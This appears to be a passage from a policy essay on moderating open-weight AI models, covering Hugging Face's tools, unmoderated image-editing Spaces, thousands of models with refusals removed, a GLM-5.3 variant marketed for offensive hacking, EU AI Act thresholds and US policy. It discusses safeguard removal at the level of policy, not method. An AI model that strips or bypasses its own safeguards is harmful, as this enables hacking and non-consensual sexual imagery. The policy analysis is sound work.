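Moderating a model is harder than moderating a photograph because a model's harmful answers don't exist until someone asks for them. Gorwa and Veale point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that AI systems can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools.

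Hugging Face can remove a model, suspend the account that uploaded it, or let the uploader approve each download. A demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* uses this approval step to reproduce Z.ai's application form, with a person reviewing every request. Approving downloads would suit a staged release, but an approved user can pass the files on.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that the hub works with a security company to scan models for malicious code. Like Safetensors, the scans protect only the person who downloads a model.

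Anyone can also report a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion. This makes moderation more transparent, but it may discourage someone who finds a dangerous ability and doesn't want to advertise it.

Hugging Face has more power over Spaces, the apps people use on its website without downloading anything. It can shut one down or require a filter that users can't remove. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026 and found signs of output moderation in only 3% of those it audited. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Hugging Face's rules forbid such images when the person hasn't consented. It can enforce its rules most easily on these apps, so this is a worse failure than missing a few files in its huge collection of models.

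### Unrestricted or malicious?

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported on November 11, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags showing that someone had removed their safeguards. The practice is older than GLM-5.3, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already examined 8,608 repositories on the site and found a growing number of such models.

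The tag count is only a rough guide to the danger. It includes models too weak to help a competent hacker and leaves out models that their uploaders didn't label.

Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. But a model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed for crime, and the policy leaves unclear whether it is allowed. Hugging Face can also act case by case on content that breaks no specific rule, though ConductAtlas notes that the company doesn't define its criteria for doing so.

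In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other unrestricted models, including another version of GLM-5.3, stayed up, as did models that other uploaders advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated these models differently.

If the hub is judging models by how uploaders describe them, an uploader can comply by giving the model a more neutral name. The hub could instead test what models do, but the original GLM-5.3 can already build exploits, so a test of ability alone would flag it along with the modified versions. A workable rule would probably have to consider a model's ability, its refusal rate and how its uploader presents it.

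People who defend hosting these models argue that removing refusals doesn't give a model a criminal purpose. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Nobody seems to have measured that. Some security teams do need a model that won't refuse them, but Hugging Face investigated its own break-in with an open-weight model whose safeguards hadn't been removed.

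Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. But he also thinks they are "a natural magnet for the bad guys", and that offering them to everyone is different from a determined criminal removing the safeguards on their own. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to refusal removal, feels torn and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

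Woodward's distinction gives hubs their best reason to take down models whose safeguards have been removed, since takedowns mainly hinder people who can't remove the safeguards themselves. Security researchers could still get these models through gated access, with some extra paperwork.

Takedowns work less well when users organise against them. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Its users downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Hugging Face later removed only some of the models that journalists sent it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

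Hubs could recognise copies more reliably if they could trace which model came from which. A fingerprint identifies only exact copies, and Casper and colleagues list provenance as an area with unsolved problems.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models that developers place on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 mainly requires these developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

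Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. This is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the training code can stay private. GLM-5.3 may not qualify, since its licence requires some companies to ask for permission. Flash is more likely to qualify.

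The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft is of little use once the weights are public.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

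training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token. A model like that would reach the threshold after about

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a model with dangerous hacking skills could be above or below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the danger first. If a developer releases a model two weeks after announcing it, the Commission has little time to do that.

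### The US federal position

US federal policy has mostly encouraged open models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set a goal of encouraging open-source and open-weight models. Neither document requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights.

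When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. But an order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove synthetic sexual material, and the EU and UK have drafted plans to ban "nudify" apps, according to a report carried by jitendra.co. The Act deals with images of people, so a victim can use it to get a picture taken down, but not necessarily the model that produced it.

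### Developers abroad and anonymous modifiers

On paper, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from a foreign developer, require it to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on August 2, 2026, less than four weeks before Z.ai announced the GLM-5.3 download. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless they qualify for the open-source exemption.

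These powers work on a company that wants European customers. If a developer has no staff or sales in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. It could pressure the hubs and cloud companies that distribute the model, but people could still download it elsewhere.

The law constrains someone who modifies a model even less. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating a modifier as the developer of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Anthropic's $4,400 edit of GLM-5.3 used far less than that. Someone who made the same edit and uploaded the result would therefore have none of the Act's duties for model developers, even if their identity were known. Usually only the hub has any information about them, possibly just a username and an email address.

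Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper also co-wrote, looks at how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Distributors are often the easiest for a government to reach, because a hub or a cloud company has an address and a business to protect.

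The kind of mandatory testing Amodei wants would have the same gap. A country can require tests before a company sells or hosts a model there, but it can't easily stop its residents from downloading weights published abroad.
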